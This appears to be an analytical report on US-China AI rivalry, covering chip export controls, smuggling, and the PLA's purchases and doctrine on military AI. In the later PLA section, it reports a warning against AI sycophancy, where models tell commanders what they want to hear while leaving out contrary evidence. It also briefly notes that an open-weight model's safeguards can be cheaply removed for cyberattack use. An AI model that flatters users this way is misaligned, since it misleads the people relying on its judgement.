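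Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted the downloads. Their figures include downloads by users in China and the United States, and don't show whether anyone went on to use the models. Still, they suggest that Chinese developers have a larger audience abroad than one would expect from their computing power alone. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, so developers who want to run a strong model on their own machines have good reason to choose a Chinese one.

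The robot figures, from the International Federation of Robotics, show how fast China is automating its factories. They are weaker evidence about AI, because many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without learning. The Fortune commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that American businesses are adopting AI itself more slowly than Chinese ones.

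Nearly half of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China, according to MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. It defined top researchers as roughly the best fifth of those whose papers a leading AI conference accepted. Many of those who studied in China had moved to the United States, so the American lead in talent depends partly on Chinese graduates continuing to come and stay. China now leads in published research, with 41 percent of the top papers, according to the Stanford index.

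China does not yet gain an advantage in AI from its electricity supply, because it lacks the chips to use the power. American companies have the chips but often struggle to get enough electricity for new data centers. If China learned to make good chips in large numbers, its power supply would matter a great deal.

### How the export controls work

American companies need a license from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China, and from October 2022 the department's default was to refuse. The rules identify advanced chips mainly by technical performance, so Nvidia could design the H20 chip to comply with them.

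Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority to apply its export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip depends on some American software or equipment, so even a chip made in Taiwan can need an American license. The Cairo Review essay criticizes the first controls for drawing Japan and the Netherlands, which make important chipmaking machines, into a dispute they had not chosen.

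The government has repeatedly changed the rules since 2022, revising the performance limits and later adding more chipmaking tools and many Chinese companies to its control lists. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. According to the Fortune commentary, the Commerce Department has approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, though they may not all have been delivered. The commentary also cites a New York Times report that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty building as its registered address.

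### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese companies' statements and behavior are strong evidence that the export controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. Chinese companies also pay smugglers for chips and rent computers in other countries, which they would not do if they could easily get equally good chips at home.

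Reports from late November 2026 suggest that the shortage is getting worse. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. EconoTimes reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's gap could grow from six months to a year or more. Ahmed blames the controls, but also a crackdown on distillation and China's still-maturing chips and software. Even if these forecasts come true, it will be hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

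Four years after the controls began, Chinese models were about six to eight months behind American ones by CAISI's measurements, close to Epoch's average gap since 2023. The controls may have kept China from catching up completely, but they have not produced a visibly growing lead.

One reason is that Chinese developers get a lot out of the computing power they have. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly 1/120 as many, for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Yet the two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index, 147 for Grok 4 and 145 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than other American companies. Coming second also makes training cheaper, since the follower can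 copy what worked.

Critics say US export controls on chips have created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei customers who could not buy elsewhere, and their orders fund the development of better chips. Paul Triolo, in the Cairo Review, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and argues that the controls have also cost companies outside China hundreds of billions of dollars. The best evidence for the critics is Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect domestic chipmakers.

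It is harder to show that the controls began this effort. In August 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei surprised Washington by selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China. But analysts had found a Chinese chip of the same generation in July 2022, before the controls, and the 2017 plan had called high-end chips a national weakness. The controls more likely sped up work that China would have done anyway. So far they have probably hurt Chinese AI developers more than they have helped them, since Huawei still cannot meet demand. That could change once Chinese factories catch up, and the United States would then have lost both chip sales to China and most of its leverage.

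### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The controls' effectiveness depends on how well they are enforced. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to the Fortune commentary. That was about a third of the country's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

The best-known suspected route for chips into China runs through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that was involved in at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments. The US Justice Department is investigating whether the chips ended up in China but has not shown that they did. The New York Times has reported that China's Ministry of State Security made evading the controls on AI technology a national priority.

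Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centers in Southeast Asia, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. If this estimate and the smuggling estimate are both right and refer to the same total, smuggling and renting together provide more than half of it. The two may not be comparable, because the smuggling estimate counts chips inside China and the rental estimate counts chips outside it.

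In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. Its announcement (BIS 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, and that it should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls. The rule took effect on November 19 and works mainly by restricting chip sales, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there.

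The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation chips can do. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller customers. The threshold applies to the combined chips in linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large customer's work among several buildings. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

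The Fortune commentary objects that the rule controls the sale of hardware but not its rental. That is a little too harsh, because data centers that already serve large Chinese customers must get a license within 90 days to avoid restrictions on future purchases. But the rule still depends heavily on what chip sellers know about their customers' customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

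In 2025 Triolo raised a more basic objection to such rules, arguing that the military reason for controlling rented chips was weak because no Chinese company with military links would send sensitive data to a foreign data center. He may be right about sensitive data, but a company could still train a general-purpose model abroad and bring it home for any use.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

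These measures matter less if a country's power depends more on how widely it uses AI than on whether it leads in frontier models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained the most from past industrial revolutions were those that adopted new technologies most widely, which were not always the ones that dominated the newest industries.

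Ding's argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that can improve work in almost every industry. They raise a country's productivity slowly, often over decades, because businesses have to reorganize around them and workers have to learn new skills. A country therefore needs many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry. But the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and standardized parts through its factories more effectively, and trained many mechanical engineers to work with them. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because Japanese companies had taken the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. But American businesses outside the computer industry adopted computers more widely,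 and Japan never caught up. Ding similarly attributes Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution to the many mechanics who could build and repair machines across different trades.

Three cases are a small sample, and these countries differed in other ways, such as size and natural resources. The theory concerns economic growth over decades, so it is of little use for judging a weapon that could decide a war next year. But it is a good reason not to treat a six-month lag in models as a six-month lag in national power.

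The theory doesn't clearly favor either country. Ding has argued that people overestimate China's technological power because China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. China's government now seems to be trying to fix this with its "AI Plus" policy, and if the Fortune commentary is right about American businesses, the United States may be the country that has trouble spreading AI. Comparable figures on how much AI raises productivity in each country would help settle the question more than another benchmark would.

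Supporters of the race can reply that AI may break the historical pattern by speeding up AI research. Factories nationwide had to adopt electricity before it did much for national productivity. But only the few companies that build AI need to adopt it for AI research, so their lead could grow before most businesses had changed anything. Very capable AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies, because it could do much of the work that once required newly trained engineers.

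Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Machinists used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers designed new computers on old ones, yet the countries that spread these technologies still did best. The reply therefore holds only if AI improves itself much faster than those technologies did, and faster than rivals can copy the results. In that case the gap in ability should widen, even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch's figures for 2026 are consistent with the leaders speeding up, but cover too short a period to show that the leaders are pulling away. A longer lag in 2027 would only weakly support the reply if the new chip rule and the crackdown on distillation took effect at the same time.

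## What is known about China's military use of AI

The PLA can benefit from AI without the world's best models if its models are good enough for military work and its units know how to use them. Outsiders know a good deal about what the PLA has tried to buy and from whom, but much less about what works. Most of their evidence comes from purchasing notices, which the PLA published to attract bids from companies.

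### What the PLA means by intelligentization

Intelligentization is the last of three overlapping stages in China's plan to modernize its forces, after mechanization and informatization. An informatized headquarters can show an officer video from a drone. In an intelligentized one, software would also pick out the vehicles in the video, compare them with radar and radio signals, identify the likely command post and suggest how to attack it.

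Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in a speech to the Communist Party's congress in October 2017, three months after the State Council released its AI plan. In the same speech, he called for the PLA to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, so it was supposed to adopt AI while it was still replacing old equipment.

Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war, and that definitions of the term are deliberately vague. Foreign analysts therefore have no official target to measure its progress against.

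Many Chinese strategists think AI could let the PLA catch up with the US military or even pass it. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve".

### Why the PLA wants AI in command

One reason is speed. A commander who can observe, understand, decide and act faster than the enemy can leave them reacting to events that are already over. Modern sensors produce far more information than staff officers can read, so software that sorts it could save a lot of time.

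AI also suits the PLA's theory of how to win, which it calls "system destruction warfare". Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA hopes to paralyze an enemy by striking the key nodes of its forces, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. A fleet that has lost its links to satellites and headquarters may be unable to fight well even if every ship is still afloat. The PLA wants AI to help find the key nodes, because it is hard to tell from outside which ones the rest of a force depends on.

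The PLA's own networks would be an equally attractive target. CSET suggests that the PLA may respond by putting AI directly into weapons and vehicles, so that they can keep operating when they lose contact with headquarters. This would also make them harder for a commander to call back.

Hardly any PLA officers have commanded troops in a major war, because China has not fought one since 1979. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) describes a related plan to develop AI-enabled simulations that would give inexperienced forces practice and produce training data for an eventual "command brain".

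Some of the distrust is political. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that only two members of the commission remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that both the purges and the interest in AI arise because Xi does not fully trust the army's competence. Nouwens had suggested a few months earlier that if corruption continued among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal ones.

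An AI system that gives good advice can help a weak officer, but it does little to guard against a disloyal one unless it can report to someone else or act without the officer's consent. The public evidence is mostly about systems that advise, so Lim and Nouwens offer a plausible account of what Xi might want rather than proof of what the PLA is building.

### What the PLA was buying in 2020

CSET researchers made an early attempt to count the PLA's AI purchases. They searched more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. They calculated that about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November of that year involved AI or autonomy. Since 343 is only about half a percent of 66,000, that percentage must refer to a narrower group of contracts.

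The researchers thought the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. This was a minimum estimate, because the PLA does not publish all its contracts. Most of the purchases seemed to be for analyzing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognize targets.

CSET also found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, while laboratories linked to the military were working on target recognition and fire control, which such weapons would need. The same technology can help a human gunner, so the research doesn't show that the officers were overruled.

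These contracts predate the powerful language models that now get most of the attention, but they show that the PLA was buying AI well before DeepSeek existed. At that time, AI was still a small part of its purchasing.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

China's leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Under Xi, military-civil fusion mainly brings civilian technology into the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) tested how far this has gone, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024.

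They found 3,789 organizations that had bid for contracts and 1,560 that had won at least one. They then looked up the ownership, age and location of the 338 that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Disclosed value of their contracts | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | about $747,000 |
| Companies declaring no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | about $170,000 |
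| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | about $161,000 |

The old defense industry still gets most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. But companies that declare no state ownership won 764, and two-thirds of them were less than 15 years old.

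The most successful of them was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech recognition company iFlytek. Its 20 contracts included a speech translation system and a decision support system. Others sold drones or software for analyzing satellite images.

McFaul and colleagues relied on what these companies say about their own ownership, and expect that many have informal or hidden ties to the state. For example, Sichuan Tengden counts as a private supplier, but its founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. It sold the PLA the TB-001, a combat drone that the Rocket Force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. In the past, only state companies supplied complete weapons of this kind.

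Civilian universities also work for the PLA. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, Tsinghua University seven and East China Normal University five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. An Australian register of Chinese universities' defense ties rated East China Normal "low risk", so a foreign university that relied on the register before starting a joint robotics project would have missed these contracts.

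The PLA published 1,039 award notices for AI purchases from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16 percent, but their figures give 20 percent. The sums were small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that included a price added up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. This total is lower than CSET's earlier estimate of $1.6 billion a year, but that doesn't show that spending fell, because CSET's estimate was meant to cover the PLA as a whole.

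Private companies seem to compete fairly well, winning 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 percent for state companies. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so these rates leave out many losing bids. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether government policy led private companies to sell to the army. China's technology industry grew greatly in the same period, and some of its companies might have done so anyway.

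These contracts give some support to Kahl and Mitre's view that military-civil fusion helps China turn commercial technology into military capability. They are also consistent with Paul Triolo's claim that the companies building China's most advanced models have little connection with the military. The PLA's leading private suppliers mostly sold it more specialized products. But an army can now use an advanced model without any connection to the company that made it, since most of China's leading developers let anyone download their models.

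### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants before choosing a supplier, are more informative than award notices, which often have only a title and a price. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

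Many units wanted decision support systems. Some asked for software that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. At least one wanted a system to help commanders plan responses to major events at home or abroad. Other requests related more directly to combat, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

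Most targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about judging the damage after a strike. The PLA wanted software to detect camouflaged targets, combine images from satellites and drones, and help missiles distinguish a target from its background.

The PLA was especially interested in ships and submarines. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. PLA units asked for AI that could recognize submarines from sonar data and help torpedoes home in on them. The units also wanted to map underwater noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels through water. AI needs data on what a part of the ocean normally sounds like before it can pick out an unusual sound there. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the same measurements are useful for fishing and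 weather forecasting, but assume that the PLA has a military or security purpose.

The PLA requested software to work out a satellite's orbit, orientation and likely equipment, and AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals. China has already shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit. The requests are harder to interpret because they were short and often mentioned only an "algorithm", which might use ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. The Chinese word for "target" can also simply mean an object that someone is observing.

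The PLA also asked for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video and sound that imitate real people or events. One unit wanted a library of material in at least ten languages, with tools for swapping faces and heads and for creating scenes with matching voices. Another wanted portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. Other requests were for software to detect deepfakes.

Some of the surveillance requests may have been for tools to monitor the PLA's own personnel. One was for a tool that could search a phone's payment records for gambling, and another was for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people. An army worried about corruption and blackmail would have reason to monitor its soldiers this way, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, Chinese civilians or others.

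Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. The PLA was probably paying for prototypes and expected many of them to fail. Short deadlines help an army learn quickly what works. But the PLA often required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excluded some of the newest companies.

A request doesn't show that the PLA has a working weapon, because a company still has to build what the unit asked for, the unit has to test it, and other units have to adopt it and learn to use it. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any of these systems performed. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests wouldn't give a success rate either, because the PLA may not publish both a request and an award notice for every project.

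Many of the requests were too vague or had several purposes, so the researchers did not count them by purpose. Their emphasis on submarines is therefore a judgment rather than a statistic. They also left out references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers have to trust much of their account. Even so, purchasing documents are better evidence of the PLA's priorities than essays about future war, because a unit that issues one has to set a budget and a delivery date.

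### DeepSeek, Qwen and American models

More recent documents show the PLA trying to use the same language models that civilians use. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

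The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China added to this evidence on November 20 with a joint report that examined PLA purchasing records and included an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records that show Chinese military interest in commercial language models from at least October 2024. That month, the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a notice dated July 10, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where soldiers practice on computer systems, and asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".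 The committees cited in the article did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a cyber range notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The two notices may belong to one project, or two units may have copied the same wording. The notices should not count as separate evidence until someone compares the originals.

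The committees' most serious claim is that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact with Zhipu, but they did not describe any of the conversations. If the committees are right, the visits are evidence against Triolo's view of China's leading developers. But the committees were warning Americans against relying on Chinese models, and part of their evidence is classified. A contract or a payment would be much stronger evidence than the visits.

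The PLA may not need Zhipu's help, however. The committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can download the model, and users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A PLA cyber unit could therefore use it without Zhipu's knowledge, as could criminals or another country's army.

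American models have also helped Chinese military researchers. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that researchers had used the outputs of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese AI systems for defense, a military use of distillation. Recorded Future (2025), a company that studies cyber threats, had already judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese ones, to build intelligence tools. Papers and patents show what researchers tried, but many never lead to equipment that soldiers use.

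McFaul and Bresnick conclude that American export controls on chips also slow the PLA, because it relies on models that private Chinese companies trained on American-designed chips. They found hundreds of PLA requests for such chips. In May 2025 one PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signals. The United States does not allow China to buy H100s. The requests show that some units are willing to rely on American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA would not do so because of the security risk. Many other units require Chinese technology.

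Their argument is stronger for training new models than for using existing ones. Export controls may delay the next DeepSeek model and whatever the PLA builds on it. But the controls can do little to stop a laboratory that needs only 16 chips, because smugglers had brought the equivalent of hundreds of thousands into China by the end of 2025.

### The PLA's own doubts

Chinese military writers are less confident about AI than the purchasing notices might suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 of them, or 45 percent, discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16.

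Some of their worries would apply to any army. They doubted that networks would survive cyberattacks and intense fighting, and that commanders could trust AI's output. An unreliable system might kill civilians, fire on friendly troops or escalate a crisis. Other problems seemed more specific to China, including poor collection and management of military data, a shortage of high-end sensors, and weak standards for testing. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military.

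These articles are useful because the authors were writing in Chinese for other specialists and had little reason to mislead them. But some authors may not have known about secret projects, and others may have censored themselves. Since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. Someone who calls for better sensors may think the current ones are bad, or may just want funding for sensor research. The articles are also several years old, and China's language models have improved a great deal since then.

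More recently, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, PLA Daily, warned in June 2026 of AI "sycophancy", according to Liu (2026) in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. PLA Daily blamed the way developers train models, which includes feedback from people. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a model can learn to agree. A commander who expects an attack from the north might then get a persuasive summary of the evidence for it that omits signs of an attack from the south.

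PLA Daily called generative AI's tendency to agree with its users a "severe threat" and said the danger was far greater in war than in daily life. It could be especially bad in an army whose officers already hesitate to contradict their superiors, because the software would tend to agree with commanders too. The article also described generative AI as rapidly entering command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, which is modest evidence that the PLA is using it.

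PLA Daily has long published articles insisting that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases saying that a human makes the final decision or is responsible for it. Such phrases appeared in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which rose from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. As a share of that coverage, articles with these phrases rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

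Lim takes the repetition as evidence of the PLA's official position rather than of what officers privately believe. It's unclear how much that position would limit AI in practice. A commander with 30 seconds to approve a list of targets still makes the final decision, but may not have time to question the list. If the purges have removed the most experienced officers, their replacements may be less able to notice when the software is wrong.

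*Peace Disease*, a study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives broader reasons to doubt that the PLA could use AI well in a war. The study is based partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. The researchers think the PLA is improving almost everywhere but could have serious trouble hunting submarines, coordinating its services and hitting targets it had not planned for in advance. Each unit also has a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions or lead to disagreements in combat.

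The PLA has been asking for AI in several of these weak areas, so its many requests for help with detecting submarines are as much a sign of weakness as of strength. AI might fix some of the problems, since better software can improve the analysis of sonar data. It would do much less to resolve disagreements between commanders and commissars, and faster advice would help little if the people receiving it could not act quickly.

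Corruption could also make the AI itself worse. Jones and colleagues mention falsified training certificates, evaluations and maintenance records. An AI system that learned from those records would underestimate how often equipment breaks down and overestimate how well units perform. Nouwens lists a lack of trustworthy data among the main obstacles to AI in command.

Jones and colleagues chose to study the PLA's weaknesses because they thought others had focused too much on China's strengths, so their assessment is incomplete. Their interviewees saw Chinese forces from outside and in peacetime, so they could judge how a ship's crew behaved but probably not how well its software worked. Jones and colleagues also say that every military, including America's, would face serious problems in a war between major powers.

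### What is established, likely and unknown

The PLA has been buying AI since at least 2020, for uses ranging from equipment repair to satellite tracking, and private companies and civilian universities supply some of it. Units have also tried to obtain DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. These conclusions come from different teams' studies of several collections of the PLA's own documents. The teams were not fully independent, because Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul worked on most of the recent CSET studies.

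Some PLA units probably already use language models for translation, summaries and other office or intelligence work. These tasks need little special equipment, ordinary businesses routinely use the same models for them, and mistakes are usually easy to correct. The PLA has probably also tested prototypes for tracking ships and controlling groups of drones. It is much less certain whether any of them would work against an enemy that was jamming signals and using decoys.

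AI that takes over a large part of command is probably still some way off. In October 2025, Nouwens called it a distant prospect, even for the PLA researchers who consider it the next big step. AI has improved quickly since then, so the models may no longer be the obstacle. The PLA would still need reliable data, realistic tests and officers who know when to ignore its recommendations.

Nobody outside China can say how many units use AI, how well it works or what the PLA's secret programs contain. Nouwens thinks there is too little reliable information to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Outsiders also don't know whether the PLA follows its own rule about commanders in exercises, or how much time officers have to check an AI recommendation.

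Analysts would learn more from repeat orders than from more procurement requests. If several units bought the same system in larger numbers after a trial, that would suggest the prototype had worked. Nouwens proposes watching civilian industry as well, because the PLA is more likely to be able to use AI for command once Chinese companies have used it successfully for complicated decisions.

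## What each military publishes and what it hides

Most of what foreign researchers know about the PLA's use of AI comes from documents the PLA put online, and China's government has been cutting off access to them. The American military publishes much more, including its AI strategy and its rules for autonomous weapons, but it too reveals little about how AI performs in war.

### What China has closed off

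In February 2025, ten Chinese government and military departments jointly issued rules on military information online, which took effect on March 1. *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025), published in China Daily, summarizes the rules' 30 articles. People may spread material about the army's "glorious history", its modernization and the heroism of its soldiers. They may not defame the Party's leadership of the army, attack China's defense policy, or publish military secrets or unreleased information about deployments, training or weapons.

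China's ban on unreleased military information goes well beyond secrets, and could cover a photograph of a new drone taken from a public road. Chinese military enthusiasts used to be a key source on new equipment, as Hope (2025) explains in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*. Websites must now verify military-themed accounts and keep records of their owners' personal data. In August 2025 the internet regulator publicized cases against accounts that had broken the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China investigation into illegal and irregular military-related self-media accounts* (2025).

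The PLA's textbooks are also out of date. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, considers the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* the most authoritative available, because of its detailed strategic thinking and its authors' standing. A 2020 edition from another military institution mostly repeats older ideas. *Science of Campaigns*, the one authoritative book on how the PLA would carry out a landing or a blockade, dates from 2006, eleven years before Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. PLA participants in unofficial talks suggested to Morris that no new edition of the strategy textbook was coming. It may not have been written, or it may be for internal readers only.

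In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations, partly in response to the spread of "intelligence, stealth, and unmanned weaponry". The guidelines contain newer doctrine than the textbooks, but the PLA has never released the full text.

Several years ago the PLA also cut off access to its air force and navy newspapers. *China Military Science*, one of its two leading journals, no longer seems available to the public either. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) reports that foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China's main archive of academic journals in 2023. Some access returned the next year, but some journals on national security did not come back. Bresnick's study of 130 Chinese articles on military AI would probably be harder to repeat now.

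China published a defense white paper about every two years from 1998, but has not published one since July 2019. The government still publishes white papers on other subjects, including one on international cooperation in AI released on October 31, 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released* (2026). The absence of new defense papers may matter less than it seems, because the old ones contained few details. The 2019 paper mentioned only one development in missiles and nuclear forces, that a new missile had entered service, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019).

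The PLA's purchasing notices are much more informative, but the thousands that Probasco and colleagues collected from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online. The PLA still issues new ones, and researchers and congressional investigators have found notices from March and August 2025 and July 2026, all after the new rules took effect. Anyone who wants to study them has to copy them before they disappear.

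These losses look worse because they follow an unusually open period. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, writes that specialists remember the 2000s and early 2010s as the best years for public information on China. In the 1960s, the CIA relied partly on refugees and smuggled newspapers to learn about conditions in China.

### Military AI in the 2025 arms control paper

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office released *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It has a short section on military AI. The paper says that human beings must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. It denies that China is in an AI arms race or ever will be. It also says that China "advances its military intelligence" according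 to its own needs, which almost certainly refers to intelligentization rather than espionage.

The section names no Chinese AI system, military unit or budget. It mentions drone swarms and AI-assisted systems only as features of "recent regional conflicts". It does not specify which weapons are "relevant" or what a person must do to control one.

In a passage on nuclear weapons, the paper argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. China has long answered questions about the size of its arsenal by pointing to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That argument works less well for AI, because the whole world would know if China broke its nuclear promise, but it could break a promise of human control every day without anyone outside the headquarters finding out.

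### Why China hides

Chinese writers usually explain the secrecy by their country's weakness. A research fellow at a Chinese foreign policy institute argued in Beijing Review (2012) that openness about military strength helps a strong country deter its enemies but shows a weak country's enemies where to attack. The article retells a story from a classic Chinese novel in which a general saves an undefended fortress by making the enemy suspect a trap. Secrecy can protect a weak army in the same way, because its enemy can't see the gaps and has to allow for strengths that may not exist.

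This is a sincere belief, not just an excuse for foreigners. Mastro studied over 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found a consistent belief that openness gives an opponent operational advantages and that only the strong can use openness to deter. Clarke (2025) cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who traces the secrecy in China's arms control diplomacy to its long experience as the weaker nuclear power. The PLA's interest in AI gives it another reason to hide weaknesses. For example, its requests for help finding submarines show the US Navy where the PLA is having trouble.

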